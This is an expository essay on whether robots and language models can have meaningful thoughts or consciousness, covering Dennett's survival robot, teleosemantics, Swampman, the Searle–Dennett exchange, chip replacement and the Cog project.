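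Dennett could avoid the circle by not sorting organs into kinds. He could follow the eagle's wing back through its own line of descent and ask what selection has favoured it for lately, which is flying. He could do the same for the eagle's eye and get seeing, without having to decide whether an amphibian's eye is the same kind of thing. How far back "lately" goes is vague, but Dennett accepted this sort of vagueness about the frogs in the zoo. Nanay's point about the shirt is harder to answer, because Dennett needs more than the fact that selection helps to explain why we have minds.

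### Four claims about original intentionality

Dennett repeated his argument in a 1990 essay called "The Myth of Original Intentionality". In 2005 the philosophers Ken Aizawa and Fred Adams replied to it in the journal *Philosophical Psychology*, in an article called "Defending Non-Derived Content". They distinguished four claims that Dennett seems to be making:

1. Human beings don't have original intentionality.
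2. Human beings have only derived intentionality.
3. Original intentionality is no different from the derived kind.
4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

They concluded that Dennett fails to establish any of the four for the contents of thoughts.

These claims don't all fit together, so it helps to separate them. If original and derived intentionality are no different, it makes no sense to say that people have only the derived kind. Even if people lack original intentionality, something else might have it. Dennett said that if anything has it, natural selection does.

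Adams explained their main objection in a comment on the blog post *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009). He thinks Dennett confuses two senses of "derived". Evolution produced the first mind, so that mind was causally derived from things that came before it. But a symbol's meaning is derived in the relevant sense only if some other mind gave it that meaning. The first mind on earth can't have got its meanings this way because there was no earlier mind to give it any, unless one believes in God, which Adams and Aizawa do not.

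In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett was astonished that philosophers dismissed the idea that we are survival machines for our genes, even though the biology behind it isn't controversial. But Aizawa and Adams can accept the biology and still reject his conclusion. They point out that even if we have some innate knowledge, our genes don't use it to represent anything.

John Haugeland's work leads to the same objection. *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* reports that he compared derived intentionality to the image in a photocopy. A photocopy may be made from another photocopy, but the first one must have been made from an image that wasn't a photocopy. In a footnote, Haugeland said that intentionality is derived only if it comes from something else *with the same content*. A map gets its content from mapmakers who believe that Sacramento is north-east of San Francisco. A driver's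 belief about Sacramento doesn't get its content from her genes in this way, because genes have no beliefs. By Haugeland's definition, her belief can therefore have original intentionality even though evolution produced her brain.

Aizawa and Adams must also explain what gives a thought its content if nobody gave it one. Adams mentions theories like Fodor's, which rely on causal connections between symbols and things in the world. Menary (2010) calls the lack of a worked-out theory "a glaring hole" in their position. He also asks how much the distinction between derived and underived representations matters, since Aizawa and Adams concede that the two needn't differ in content. For example, a map and a belief can both place Sacramento correctly. But the distinction does matter to Dennett's argument, because he claims to know where our thoughts get their content.

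### Coming from a source and depending on it

Someone who learned French from a teacher would still speak it if the teacher forgot every word. Her French is historically derived from the teacher, meaning that he is part of how she came to have it, though it doesn't depend on him now. A cheque, however, is worth nothing if the account is empty. Its value is constitutively derived from the account, meaning that its being worth anything consists partly in its relation to that account.

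What something is now can also depend on its past. A banknote is genuine only if the central bank issued it, so a perfect copy made by someone else is still a forgery. Similarly, natural selection could be part of what makes our thoughts mean what they do, even though most of it happened long ago. Showing that it is part of this requires a further argument.

The vending machine's meaning is constitutively derived, since it changes when the machine is moved to Panama just because the new users want something different. The survival robot is a less obvious case because, after three hundred years, its engineers are dead and its owner is still unconscious, so nobody is using its states to mean anything. People who think the states' meaning still depends on the owner's purposes have to explain why.

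It is even harder to see how our thoughts could depend on our genes' interests the way the vending machine's state depends on its users' wishes. A couple who use contraception want not to have a child, even though having none would be bad for their genes. Dennett would agree, since he thought survival machines can have projects of their own. In his view, selection gave us brains with certain functions, and these functions help determine what our thoughts mean.

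Historical derivation is enough for Dennett if he only wants to show that a robot can have meaning of its own despite having been built to serve someone else's interests. Natural selection also built us to serve interests other than our own, and nobody thinks that this alone deprives our thoughts of meaning. But Dennett also claimed that our meaning is derived in just the same way as a robot's or a map's. For that he needs constitutive derivation, which the story of the survival robot doesn't establish. To establish it, he would need a theory such as Ruth Millikan's, in which a state's content depends on what selection favoured in the past.

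### Who is vulnerable to the argument

Nanay presents Searle as one of those who argue that computers can't think because their intentionality comes from the programmer. Searle did say that outsiders give a computer's symbols their meaning. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he described someone encoding information into a computer and someone else interpreting the printout. But his reason for denying that computers think is that running a program doesn't produce thoughts, so he would say the same of a computer that had no designer.

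Searle also did not think that being man-made rules out having a mind. In his review, Dennett quotes a passage in which Searle imagines doctors gradually replacing someone's brain with silicon chips. Searle thought it empirically absurd to expect the patient's thoughts and experiences to continue as before, but he accepted that it was logically possible. So he can agree that evolution made us much as engineers make robots and still keep all his beliefs about programs.

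Searle had a separate reason for denying that selection is a source of meaning. Suppose someone lists, without mentioning anything mental, all the causal relations to water that are supposed to make a creature believe that water is wet. Searle said that something could have all these relations and still lack the belief, and he expected accounts based on natural selection to fail too. He called this an extension of the Chinese room argument, but if the Chinese room doesn't show that every program lacks meaning, it gives even weaker support to this broader claim. He also said that aboutness can't be something else because it is "not something else", which is hardly an argument, since one could use the same words to deny that water is H<sub>2</sub>O.

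Dennett's argument works much better against people who think a robot's goals can't be its own because its makers put them there. That view is natural for a chess computer, and Fodor had it in mind when he dismissed the vending machine. Anyone who applies it to the survival robot has to explain why it doesn't also apply to us.

They could borrow Searle's view that natural selection has no purposes, and argue that nobody gave us our goals, whereas engineers gave the robot its goals. But it would be strange if the robot's thoughts lacked meaning only because its makers had a purpose. Some parents have a child because they want someone to take over the farm, and that doesn't make the child's thoughts any less her own.

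Aizawa and Adams don't need to resist the argument when Dennett uses it on behalf of robots. Adams wrote in his comment that a machine would have a mind only if its symbols meant something to the machine itself because of its own interactions with its surroundings. He didn't say that such a machine couldn't be built. The survival robot spends four centuries finding energy, avoiding danger and deciding which other robots to trust, so it seems a good candidate for the original intentionality that Dennett thought was a myth.

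## Whether a robot's history matters

Dennett needs a theory on which natural selection partly determines what our thoughts mean. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and several other philosophers have proposed theories of roughly this kind, called teleosemantics. On these theories, a state's meaning depends on its function, and its function depends on how it came about. If these theories are right, two robots could be physically identical and yet only one of them have thoughts about anything.

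### The frog and the lead pellet

A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. The frog seems to have mistaken the pellet for a fly, but it is hard to say why this is a mistake. The signal from the frog's eye occurs whenever a small dark patch moves across the retina. If the signal means only that such a patch is moving, or if it means "fly or pellet", it was correct about the pellet. As Dennett points out, we can explain away any error the frog makes by adding another alternative to what the signal means.

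A theory on which a state means whatever causes it can't explain how a belief could be false, because anything that triggers the state counts as part of its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that many philosophers think nothing can represent the world unless it can also misrepresent it.

Teleosemantics deals with the problem by appealing to functions, which a thing can have and fail to perform. One function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that can't secrete any still has that function. Most defenders of teleosemantics think that a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same kind did that made selection favour them. Signals like the frog's helped its ancestors because the dark things they snapped at were nearly always food. So the signal is supposed to occur when there is food in front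 of the frog, and the pellet makes it false. (Searle would object at once, since he thought that nature contains no functions.)

Millikan calls such a function a "proper function". One of her examples is the dance honeybees use to show each other where to find nectar. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, explains that on her account the dance is about the nectar's location because dances that matched the location helped earlier bees survive. He also applies the account to African acacia trees. When kudu antelopes eat an acacia's leaves, the tree produces more tannin, sometimes enough to kill them. It also gives off ethylene, and within ten minutes acacias up to fifty yards downwind start producing more tannin too. On Millikan's account the gas is about the danger, although hardly anyone thinks trees have minds.

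An organ can also lose a function. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings and are no longer for flying, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection. Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg use this idea to answer Nanay's charge of circularity. They divide an organ's line of descent wherever selection for some effect started or stopped.

Selection doesn't always settle exactly what a signal means. Many animals, from fish to people, have visual machinery that responds strongly to patterns with matching left and right halves. Valentino Braitenberg asked what would have had this symmetry before there were churches and suspension bridges. Plants and landscapes generally don't, but an animal facing you does. He guessed that the machinery is for noticing that someone is looking at you. Dennett liked this explanation but thought there might be no answer to whether the signal means "predator"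 or "predator, rival or mate". Dretske wanted a definite answer and thought that learning could provide one.

### Dretske on learning

Dretske used the example of a doorbell. Its ring normally shows that someone is pressing the button, but not when a short circuit sets it off. We can still say that the ring is *supposed* to show that someone is pressing the button, because people installed the bell for that purpose. Dretske was looking for states that are supposed to show something even though nobody gave them that purpose.

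He thought that learning produces such states. Suppose a rat's brain goes into a certain state whenever a buzzer sounds, and food always follows the buzzer. At first the state has no effect on what the rat does. After enough meals, the state sends the rat to the food tray, and it has come to do this because it indicated the buzzer. Its function is now to indicate the buzzer, so if a bump on the head sets it off in silence, it misrepresents what is happening.

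Dretske also wanted meaning to affect behaviour. He thought that a murderer acts because of what his thoughts mean, not just because of the brain structures that have that meaning. Dennett replied that nothing, human or otherwise, is truly guided by meanings in this way. Things can only approximate it more or less well, just as bearings can reduce friction but never eliminate it.

When Dennett asked him about the survival robot, Dretske replied that some of its states probably would have meanings of their own, because of what it had learned in its first days or years of service. "I think we could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality," he wrote, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. Any functions the engineers built in would only be functions they had assigned, however well they had anticipated the robot's surroundings.

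If a robot spent ten years learning to find fuel and avoid floods, and its makers then copied everything in its memory into a new robot of the same model, the two would behave in exactly the same way. Yet Dretske seems committed to the odd conclusion that, on the day the new robot leaves the factory, only the old one has thoughts of its own. He could reply that the copy inherits the original's learning along with its memory. But if meaning can pass from one robot to another by copying, it is hard to see why animals couldn't inherit it too.

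On Dretske's account, whatever sets a state off during learning helps determine what the state means, while the same thing setting it off later may count as an error. Fodor objected that any line between the learning period and what follows would be arbitrary. He also complained that the account gives no meaning to states that an animal is born with. Dretske accepted this consequence because he didn't believe in innate concepts or beliefs. He thought we need to appeal to beliefs and desires only to explain behaviour that an animal has acquired during its life.

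Dennett thought Dretske had no good reason to stop at learning. Natural selection also works by trial and error, but over many generations. If wiring that changes during an animal's life can acquire a meaning through its effects, inherited wiring can acquire one in the same way over the life of the species. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls its rivals out of the nest without having learned anything, but its ancestors' successes could have given its wiring a meaning, as the meals did for the rat's.

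Dennett pointed out that there is no exact moment when natural selection gives a part a new function. A panda's thumb, for example, is an enlarged wrist bone that gradually took on a new job. Elliott Sober raised a similar question about the first *Stegosaurus* to have fins on its back, supposing that a mutation produced them and they happened to keep the animal cool. He was inclined to say that the fins were not an adaptation for cooling in that animal, but were in its descendants.

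A distinction can hold even when its boundary is blurred, as the one between children and adults does. But the blur is a bigger problem for Dretske than for Dennett, because Dretske wanted each learned state to have one definite meaning. Dennett's argument about inherited wiring also seems right, but it doesn't apply to every robot. It treats selection like learning because both work by trial and error. A robot whose engineers worked everything out on paper has been through neither, so Dretske could accept the argument and still say that the robot has no meaning of its own until it learns something.

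### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements, and by pure coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson thought the copy couldn't recognise his friends, since it "never cognized anything in the first place", and that it meant nothing by the sounds it made.

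Millikan had described a similar accident three years earlier. She imagined molecules coming together by chance to form your exact double, and denied that it would have any beliefs, intentions, fears or hopes. Her main reason was that the double had no evolutionary history, whereas Davidson's was that his copy had never learned anything.

Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts. If he climbed out of the swamp and asked for a towel, we would naturally think he wanted one. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* makes the case for him by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*. Swampman has eyes, hands and senses, and he laughs if you tickle him. On this view, any theory that denies him thoughts must be wrong.

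In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) replied that Swampman doesn't belong to the same kind as the rest of us. We can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one because frogs inherit their genes from earlier frogs, and selection weeds out harmful changes, which keeps them alike. Swampman is just like Davidson inside, so examining one will tell you about the other. But no process like this connects him to people in general, so the science of human psychology doesn't cover him. His organs have no functions either. Millikan wrote that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is, and she didn't think an activity with no purpose could count as thinking.

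This gives psychologists a reason to leave Swampman out of their studies, but it doesn't show that he has no thoughts. Visitors from another planet wouldn't belong to our species either, and we might learn nothing about them from human psychology, but they could still have beliefs. Millikan would say that the visitors have a history of their own, which is true, but then Swampman's lack of history matters, not his difference in kind.

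Her argument about reference is stronger. Millikan concluded that nothing makes Swampman's thought a thought about Davidson's wife. He would react to her just as Davidson does, but he would react the same way to a woman in Australia who looked exactly like her, if that woman moved to Berkeley, and he wouldn't recognise Davidson's wife in a good enough disguise. To explain why these cases don't count, we need to know which conditions are normal for recognising her. For Davidson, we can look at how he learned to recognise his wife, but Swampman never learned to, because he has never met anyone.

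That seems plausible for thoughts about particular people. It is harder to believe that Swampman has no thoughts about a tree when he is looking straight at it. He would also start to acquire a history. After a week of meals and conversations he would have learned things, and by Dretske's theory he could then have some thoughts.

### Dennett's refusal to decide

Dennett declined to give a verdict on Swampman. In *Get Real*, he asked whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it were atom-for-atom identical to one. He thought a biologist would take the question for a failed joke. He also asked what physicists would do if they found something that attracted iron but lacked the inner structure of a magnet. They would have much more to worry about than what to call it, because their whole theory depends on the attraction and the structure going together. Dennett took the same view of things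 that have a believer's insides and behaviour but the wrong past. He returned to these examples in 1996 in "Cow-sharks, Magnets, and Swampman".

Dennett was right that we can't expect our ordinary words to cover every impossible-sounding case. But Swampman is especially awkward for him, because his two ways of assigning meaning give different answers here. Swampman's behaviour shows all the patterns that Davidson's does, so the intentional stance would work perfectly on him. But Dennett also said that a vending machine's first coin in Panama would mean nothing if the machine had arrived there by sheer coincidence. Perhaps he should say that there is no fact about whether Swampman has beliefs on his first morning. This would fit his general view that nothing deeper settles such questions, though it would be surprising to say of someone who was talking and making requests.

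In *What really lives in the swamp?*, Richmond (2025) thinks that Swampman can teach us something even if Millikan is right that he isn't an example of a thinker. A student might believe that quantum mechanics works only if someone conscious is watching. A teacher could describe a physics laboratory in a universe without conscious beings and show that the explanations still work there, so consciousness wasn't contributing to them. Similarly, we can imagine a creature without its history and ask whether scientists' explanations of its behaviour get any worse. Richmond compares this to studies in which researchers remove part of an animal's brain to see whether a task requires it. The researchers have to be careful, because another part may take over the task.

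Whether a robot's history matters probably depends on what we want to explain. Allen points out that he would be just as likely to end his sentence with a full stop if he had come together by accident two seconds ago. So once we know a robot's present state, its history doesn't help us predict what it will do next. History matters more when we ask whether the robot has made a mistake, because we need to know what its states are supposed to do.

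### Five robots compared

Suppose five robots all behave just as a person does. Engineers designed one in every detail, trained another, and bred a third by copying the best machines of each generation with small random changes. The fourth came together by accident. These four run programs on ordinary computers. The fifth has an artificial brain that duplicates whatever it is about our brains that produces minds. The table shows whether each philosopher would say that each robot has thoughts about anything on the day it is complete. "Stated" means that the philosopher gave this verdict on such a case, and "inferred" means that it follows, or seems to follow, from other things the philosopher said.

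| Robot | Searle | Dennett | Millikan | Dretske |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed in every detail | No (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes, through its designers' purposes (inferred) | Not until it learns (stated) |
| Trained | No (inferred) | Yes (stated) | Yes (inferred) | It could, through what it has learned (stated) |
| Bred by artificial selection | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Not until it learns (inferred) |
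| Assembled by accident | No (inferred) | Won't let the case decide (stated of Swampman) | No (stated of a human double) | Not until it learns (inferred) |
| Built with the brain's causal powers | Yes (stated) | Yes (inferred) | Not because of its structure alone (inferred) | Not until it learns (inferred) |

Dennett thinks the robot's thoughts are as real as ours, and that their meaning is derived, as ours is. Dretske thought the robot has no meanings of its own until it learns, though its states can have meanings that engineers assigned.

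Searle's answers don't depend on history. He denies that the accidental robot has thoughts because it only runs a program, but he would presumably accept that Swampman has them, because Swampman has a working human brain. Millikan denies that either has thoughts, though neither she nor Searle thinks that the right behaviour is enough for having them.

Millikan's verdict on the artificial brain is the least certain. She denies that inner structure can determine what a thought refers to, so the artificial brain wouldn't have thoughts just because it was built like ours. But if engineers copied it from a living person's brain, the resemblance would be no accident, and the copy might inherit some of that person's history. Swampman inherits none of Davidson's history, because nothing about Davidson caused the tree to take his shape.

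Dennett's position on the bred robot follows from his view of living things. He says we know the laying hen's purpose because the people who redesigned it have told us. A breeder's wishes could therefore help settle what the robot's states are for, but so could what the successful machines actually did. Where the two conflict, he would say that neither is guaranteed to be right.

### Language models

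These theories suit language models better than the programs Searle discussed in 1980, because engineers train language models instead of writing out what they should say. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) starts from the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea that evolution, a system's own survival or learning from feedback can determine what counts as success for it. For a language model, the obvious candidate is training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) and small adjustments improve its predictions. Many models are then trained further, with a second model scoring their answers in place of human reviewers.

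Another approach applies Millikan's theory directly. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Grindrod argues that a language model uses a mapping between its inner states and the world to produce words. Its words would then be about things for much the same reason that a bee's dance is.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises the main objection, which is that models only ever learn to predict tokens, so if they have any beliefs, these are about which tokens tend to go together. The same problem arose with the frog, with dark patches in place of tokens. A defender can reply that a model predicts sentences about Paris well partly because some of its states track facts about Paris. But the frog's ancestors went hungry if the dark things they caught weren't food, whereas a model trained only to predict text does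 just as well by repeating a common mistake as by repeating the truth. The objection is weaker when training also rewards a model for giving correct answers or writing programs that work.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that even if Grindrod is right about the words, that wouldn't justify crediting the model with a mind. Millikan's theory seems to allow meaning without a mind, since it allows an acacia's gas to be about antelopes.

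## Whether a functionally equivalent robot would be conscious

A robot might have states that are about its battery and still feel nothing when the battery runs low. Whether a functionally equivalent robot could also lack feelings depends on what an experience is, and Searle and Dennett disagreed about this even for people.

### The pinch

In his November 1995 review, Searle asked his readers to pinch the skin of their left forearm and notice what happened. The pressure sets off nerve signals that run up the spine to the thalamus and then to the cortex. A few hundred milliseconds later, you have a mildly unpleasant feeling. The pinch also changes your dispositions to behave. For example, if someone asks whether you felt anything, you will say you did.

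Searle held that pain is the feeling itself. Nerve signals cause the feeling, and the feeling causes your response, but someone could describe the signals and the response without mentioning that anything hurt. A functionally equivalent robot would have a state with all the causes and effects of your pain, and Dennett and Searle disagreed about whether that is enough for the robot to feel pain.

Searle said that pains have a subjective ontology, meaning that they exist only as felt by someone, whereas a mountain would still be there if every creature died. This is a claim about how pains exist, which is different from the familiar point that you know about your own pain in a way other people don't.

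He also distinguished this from the sense in which opinions are subjective. Whether Van Gogh was a better painter than Renoir is partly a matter of taste. Searle's example of an objective claim, that Van Gogh died in the south of France, is false because he died near Paris, but its truth doesn't depend on taste. That a patient has back pain is an objective fact too, although the pain exists only as the patient feels it. Searle therefore thought that scientists could study subjective experiences by objective methods, and that neurologists already do.

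Science has shown that the sun only seems to sink below the horizon and that the earth is really turning. Searle denied that anyone could show in the same way that conscious experience is an illusion, because here "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Someone who seems to himself to be in pain really is in pain. Searle allowed that people can be wrong about their experiences in other ways, for example about where a pain is. Someone may feel pain in a toe after losing the whole leg, and Searle thought that even the pain in a pinched arm really occurs in the brain.

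### Dennett's theory

Dennett set out his theory in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He began by attacking what he called the Cartesian Theater, an imaginary place in the brain where everything we perceive comes together in front of an inner audience. He thought many scientists still relied on this idea when they asked exactly when a signal "enters consciousness", even though hardly anyone says they believe in such a place when asked directly.

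One of his examples was an experiment that the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau published in 1976. A red spot flashes on a screen, and a moment later a green spot flashes a little to one side. People report seeing a single spot that moves across and turns green about halfway. Yet their brains had no information about the green spot until it flashed.

Perhaps the brain delays the experience until it has both flashes and can fill in the movement between them. Or perhaps people first experience two separate spots, and their brains immediately replace that memory with one of a moving spot. Dennett argued that no evidence could show which happens, because people would have the same memories and give the same reports either way. He concluded that there is no fact about which is right.

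Dennett proposed "multiple drafts" in place of the theatre. Many processes in the brain simultaneously interpret what is going on, and they keep revising one another's work. We call the results conscious when they have lasting effects on memory, speech and action. Dennett later compared this to fame. Being famous just means having a certain effect on other people, so nobody becomes famous by entering a special room.

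Dennett also proposed a method for studying experience, called heterophenomenology, in which scientists treat what people say about their experiences as an anthropologist treats a tribe's stories about a forest god. The anthropologist records the stories and tries to explain why people tell them, without assuming that the god exists. Similarly, a scientist records a person's report that they saw a spot change colour, then looks for what in the brain led them to say so.

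Searle could accept much of this. He thought it unlikely that consciousness happened at a single place in the brain, and he called the puzzling experiments the best part of Dennett's book. But these experiments don't show that there are no experiences. If there is no exact moment at which you saw green, your experience may have begun gradually, as an illness can. Heterophenomenology is also close to what doctors do when they ask patients where it hurts. Dennett and Searle disagree about whether explaining everything a patient says about the pain would also explain the pain itself.

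Dennett thought that a functionally equivalent robot would be conscious, and his argument concerns zombies. Suppose a zombie can monitor its own inner states and also monitor that monitoring. If you pinch it, it registers damage, notices that it has registered damage, and thinks about how unpleasant this is. Dennett called such a creature a "zimbo". It would be convinced that it was conscious and would be as baffled as we are by the idea that it might not be. So your conviction that you are conscious doesn't show that you aren't a zimbo. Dennett concluded that there is no difference between us and zimbos.

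The argument shows that a zimbo would lack little that anyone could detect, but it doesn't quite show that the zimbo would lack nothing. Searle could say that pain makes you complain while some other process makes the zimbo complain, just as steam or electricity can power the same train. Dennett's best reply is that Searle then can't explain why the difference matters. Dennett asked, in a passage Searle quotes, why a zombie's "crushed hopes" should matter less than a conscious person's. Searle answered by referring readers back to his example of the pinch.

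### What Dennett said he was denying

In the exchange that followed in The New York Review of Books in December 1995, Searle wrote that Dennett "denies the existence of consciousness" while continuing to use the word. Searle reads Dennett as saying that we are zombies, not that zombies would be conscious as we are.

Dennett did write in his book that "we're all zombies". But he went on to say that nobody is conscious in the "systematically mysterious" way that some philosophers have in mind, and he added a footnote warning people not to quote him out of context. In his letter, he rejected the conviction that we know what we mean by "that feeling". He asked, "How could anyone deny that!?" and answered, "Just watch". By "that" he meant the conviction, but Searle quoted these words as proof that Dennett denied the existence of feelings.

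Dennett reminded Searle of a parable near the start of Dennett's book, about a madman who says there are no animals. When people take him to the zoo, he agrees that there are lions and ostriches but insists that they are only robots covered in fur or feathers. Dennett was warning readers that he might sound like the madman. The madman is really denying that there are animals only if an animal can't be a robot, and in the same way, Dennett is denying that there are pains only if a pain must be what Searle says it is.

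Searle also thought Dennett went wrong by assuming that science must take a third-person point of view and that nothing exists unless science can verify it. Dennett had accepted something close to the second assumption in his 1993 review. Searle had listed seven assumptions behind modern materialism, including that humans could in principle know and understand every fact in the universe. Dennett said he accepted all seven, and asked only to amend the one that made consciousness a minor matter.

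Searle's own argument has a gap. In November he wrote that if it *seems* to him exactly as if he is having conscious experiences, then he is having them. Dennett could object that seeming is just judging, and that a zimbo makes the same judgment. In December Searle wrote instead that if it *consciously* seems to him that he is conscious, then he is. This version is certainly true, but it doesn't answer someone who asks what "consciously" adds.

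Dennett claimed more in his letter than he showed. He said that Searle's view led to "self-contradiction and paradox at every turning", and Searle reasonably asked him to name one contradiction. Dennett thought he had already given some in his 1993 discussion of an operation on the brain.

### Silicon chips for brain cells

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle asked readers to imagine that their brains are deteriorating and they are slowly going blind. Doctors restore their sight by plugging silicon chips into the visual cortex. As the rest of the brain fails, the doctors keep adding chips until no brain tissue is left. Searle described three possible outcomes.

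| Outcome | What you experience | What the doctors see |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Everything, as before | Normal behaviour |
| You fade | Less and less, and finally nothing | Normal behaviour |
| You are trapped | Everything, as before | Paralysis |

In the fading outcome, you have gone blind, but you hear your own voice say, without your control, "I see a red object in front of me." In the trapped outcome, the doctors give you up for dead while you are still fully aware. Searle took the cases to show that a mind and the behaviour it normally causes can each exist without the other, and that the chips in the fading outcome duplicate the brain's inputs and outputs but not its power to produce consciousness.

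Dennett objected that this last point doesn't follow. If someone says "I see a red object" and it isn't you, the speaker may be a new consciousness produced by the chips, which uses your name and has your memories and skills. Searle had already allowed that silicon might be conscious when he described the outcome where nothing changes. According to Dennett, readers overlook the new consciousness because Searle has told them to imagine everything from the point of view of the person who is fading away.

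Dennett is right that the story leaves open whether a second consciousness has arrived. Searle could add that nobody else is there, which is no harder to imagine than the rest of the story, but imagining it doesn't tell us whether it would happen. Dennett's more serious complaint was that Searle gives us no way to find out. The doctors can't distinguish a patient who is fading from one for whom nothing has changed. The fading patient knows what is happening to him but can't tell them, and even he can't know whether there is a second consciousness. This looks like a counterexample to Searle's claim that his view of consciousness "has no untoward scientific consequences whatever".

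It is also unclear where the fading patient's horrified thoughts would take place. If the chips are functionally equivalent to the cells they replaced, the remaining brain tissue receives the same signals as before, so nothing in it changes when the horror begins. David Chalmers, who used gradual replacement to argue that silicon could be conscious, believed the brain would have no way to form such thoughts. Searle's story works better if the chips take over the patient's muscles without responding to the rest of the brain, but then they aren't functionally equivalent to the cells they replaced.

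Perhaps your experience would instead dim without your noticing. Chalmers found this hard to believe, because you would be completely wrong about your experience despite being rational and attentive. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, is less convinced. If the chips are good enough, you will say your experience hasn't changed whether or not it has, so we shouldn't rely on what people say about themselves here.

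### The evolutionary advantage of consciousness

Later in the same book, Searle suggested that consciousness evolved because it gives us much greater powers of discrimination than unconscious mechanisms would, and makes us more flexible and creative. Dennett said that this flatly contradicted Searle's claim that a machine could have all the brain's control powers without being conscious. Searle's suggestion also supports Dennett's reading of the fading outcome. If your body still behaves as flexibly and creatively as ever, then by Searle's reasoning there is probably a consciousness in it.

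The two claims conflict only if Searle meant that no unconscious mechanism could be as flexible as we are. He may have been comparing conscious animals with the unconscious ones that evolution might have produced instead. Feathers help birds fly, but aeroplanes fly without them. Similarly, consciousness could be how brains achieve flexible behaviour, even if chips could achieve it differently.

But this answer creates a problem for Searle. If consciousness makes animals more flexible, then flexible behaviour is some evidence of consciousness, at least until we know of another way to produce it. Searle can reply that we do know of another way, because a program could produce flexible behaviour. He and Dennett disagree about whether that program would itself produce consciousness.

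### Cog

Dennett (1994), in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, complained that philosophers had argued for too long about what was possible in principle. He had joined a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein, that was building a humanoid robot called Cog. The team wanted Cog to look after itself and deal with people in real time, but did not aim to make it conscious. Dennett hoped to learn from the attempt which problems were really hard.

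Dennett doubted that anyone would ever make a robot conscious in just the way we are, but for dull reasons such as cost. He dismissed the idea that a conscious being has to be born and not made. He thought it would be "preposterous nonsense" to deny that a manufactured atom-for-atom duplicate of you had feelings. He was much less definite on what Swampman's thoughts were about.

Cog was about the size of an adult and had no legs. The team planned to give it two arms, four microphones for ears, and two eyes that could shift their gaze about three times a second, nearly as fast as ours. Its brain had 64 processors, each of which was roughly equal to a Macintosh II and had one megabyte of memory. When Dennett described the project, the team had not yet attached the arms.

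The team planned a long childhood for Cog. It would start out interested in faces and wanting to keep in view a person acting as its "mother." Visitors would spend hours teaching it, and it would learn language from them. The designers could then copy what it had learned into an improved model, Cog-II.

Cog would also have had something like a response to being pinched. The motors at its elbows stuck out, so the team planned to cover them with sensitive patches that would set off an alarm if anything touched them. Dennett pointed out that a gentle touch and a painful one could send the same signal, because what the signal means depends on what the rest of the system does with it. He expected people to say that Cog's pain was only an imitation. He granted that it might be very crude, as a housefly's might be, but asked what reason they could give for calling it an imitation.

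Searle would answer that Cog had the signals and the behaviour but not the feeling. Dennett thought Cog shifted most of the burden of proof onto people who said this, which seems too generous to the robot. An alarm that makes an arm move away is much simpler than what happens in a person in pain, so even a functionalist (someone who thinks mental states are defined by what they do) could deny that Cog felt pain.

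By the end of the 1990s, Cog could follow moving objects with its eyes, reach for things it saw, turn a crank and play with a Slinky. It never had the childhood that Dennett described and never came close to holding a conversation. Work on it had stopped by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

Dennett predicted that if Cog learned to converse well, it would become one of the best sources of information about what it was "doing and feeling, and why". This was never tested with Cog. Language models now converse well, and some talk about their own consciousness, but they learned to do so from vast amounts of human writing, whereas Cog was supposed to learn from its own encounters with people and things. Schwitzgebel thinks it is reasonable to be more sceptical about a system that people have designed or selected to imitate conscious beings. By that standard, Cog's reports about itself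 would have deserved more trust than a language model's.

### The case for a biological requirement

Searle never said which of the brain's causal powers produce consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed that consciousness depends on being alive. He took the name "biological naturalism" from Searle but uses it for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't insist that they must be made of carbon.

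Part of his case is that a brain can't be divided into hardware and software. Engineers design computers so that a program gives the same result on any of them, but nerve cells don't work like this. Some signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it at an impossible number of places. Some nerve cells may also fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, so the firing would help maintain the cell as well as send a signal. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that evolution has filled the brain with dependencies of this kind.

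Silicon can behave this way too if it evolves. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some of the winning designs worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room.

If Cao is right, nobody could carry out the replacement that Searle imagined, because no chip would do exactly what a nerve cell does. Searle, however, granted that a chip could have all the brain's control powers. Cao's point is closer to Dennett's guess in "Fast Thinking" that only organic material might be quick enough. It is a reason to doubt that anyone could build a functionally equivalent robot from silicon, but not a reason to think that such a robot would be unconscious.

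Seth's positive argument starts from the idea that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, and they serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks that moods and emotions are how this regulation feels from within, and that beneath all our other experiences there may be a basic feeling of being alive.

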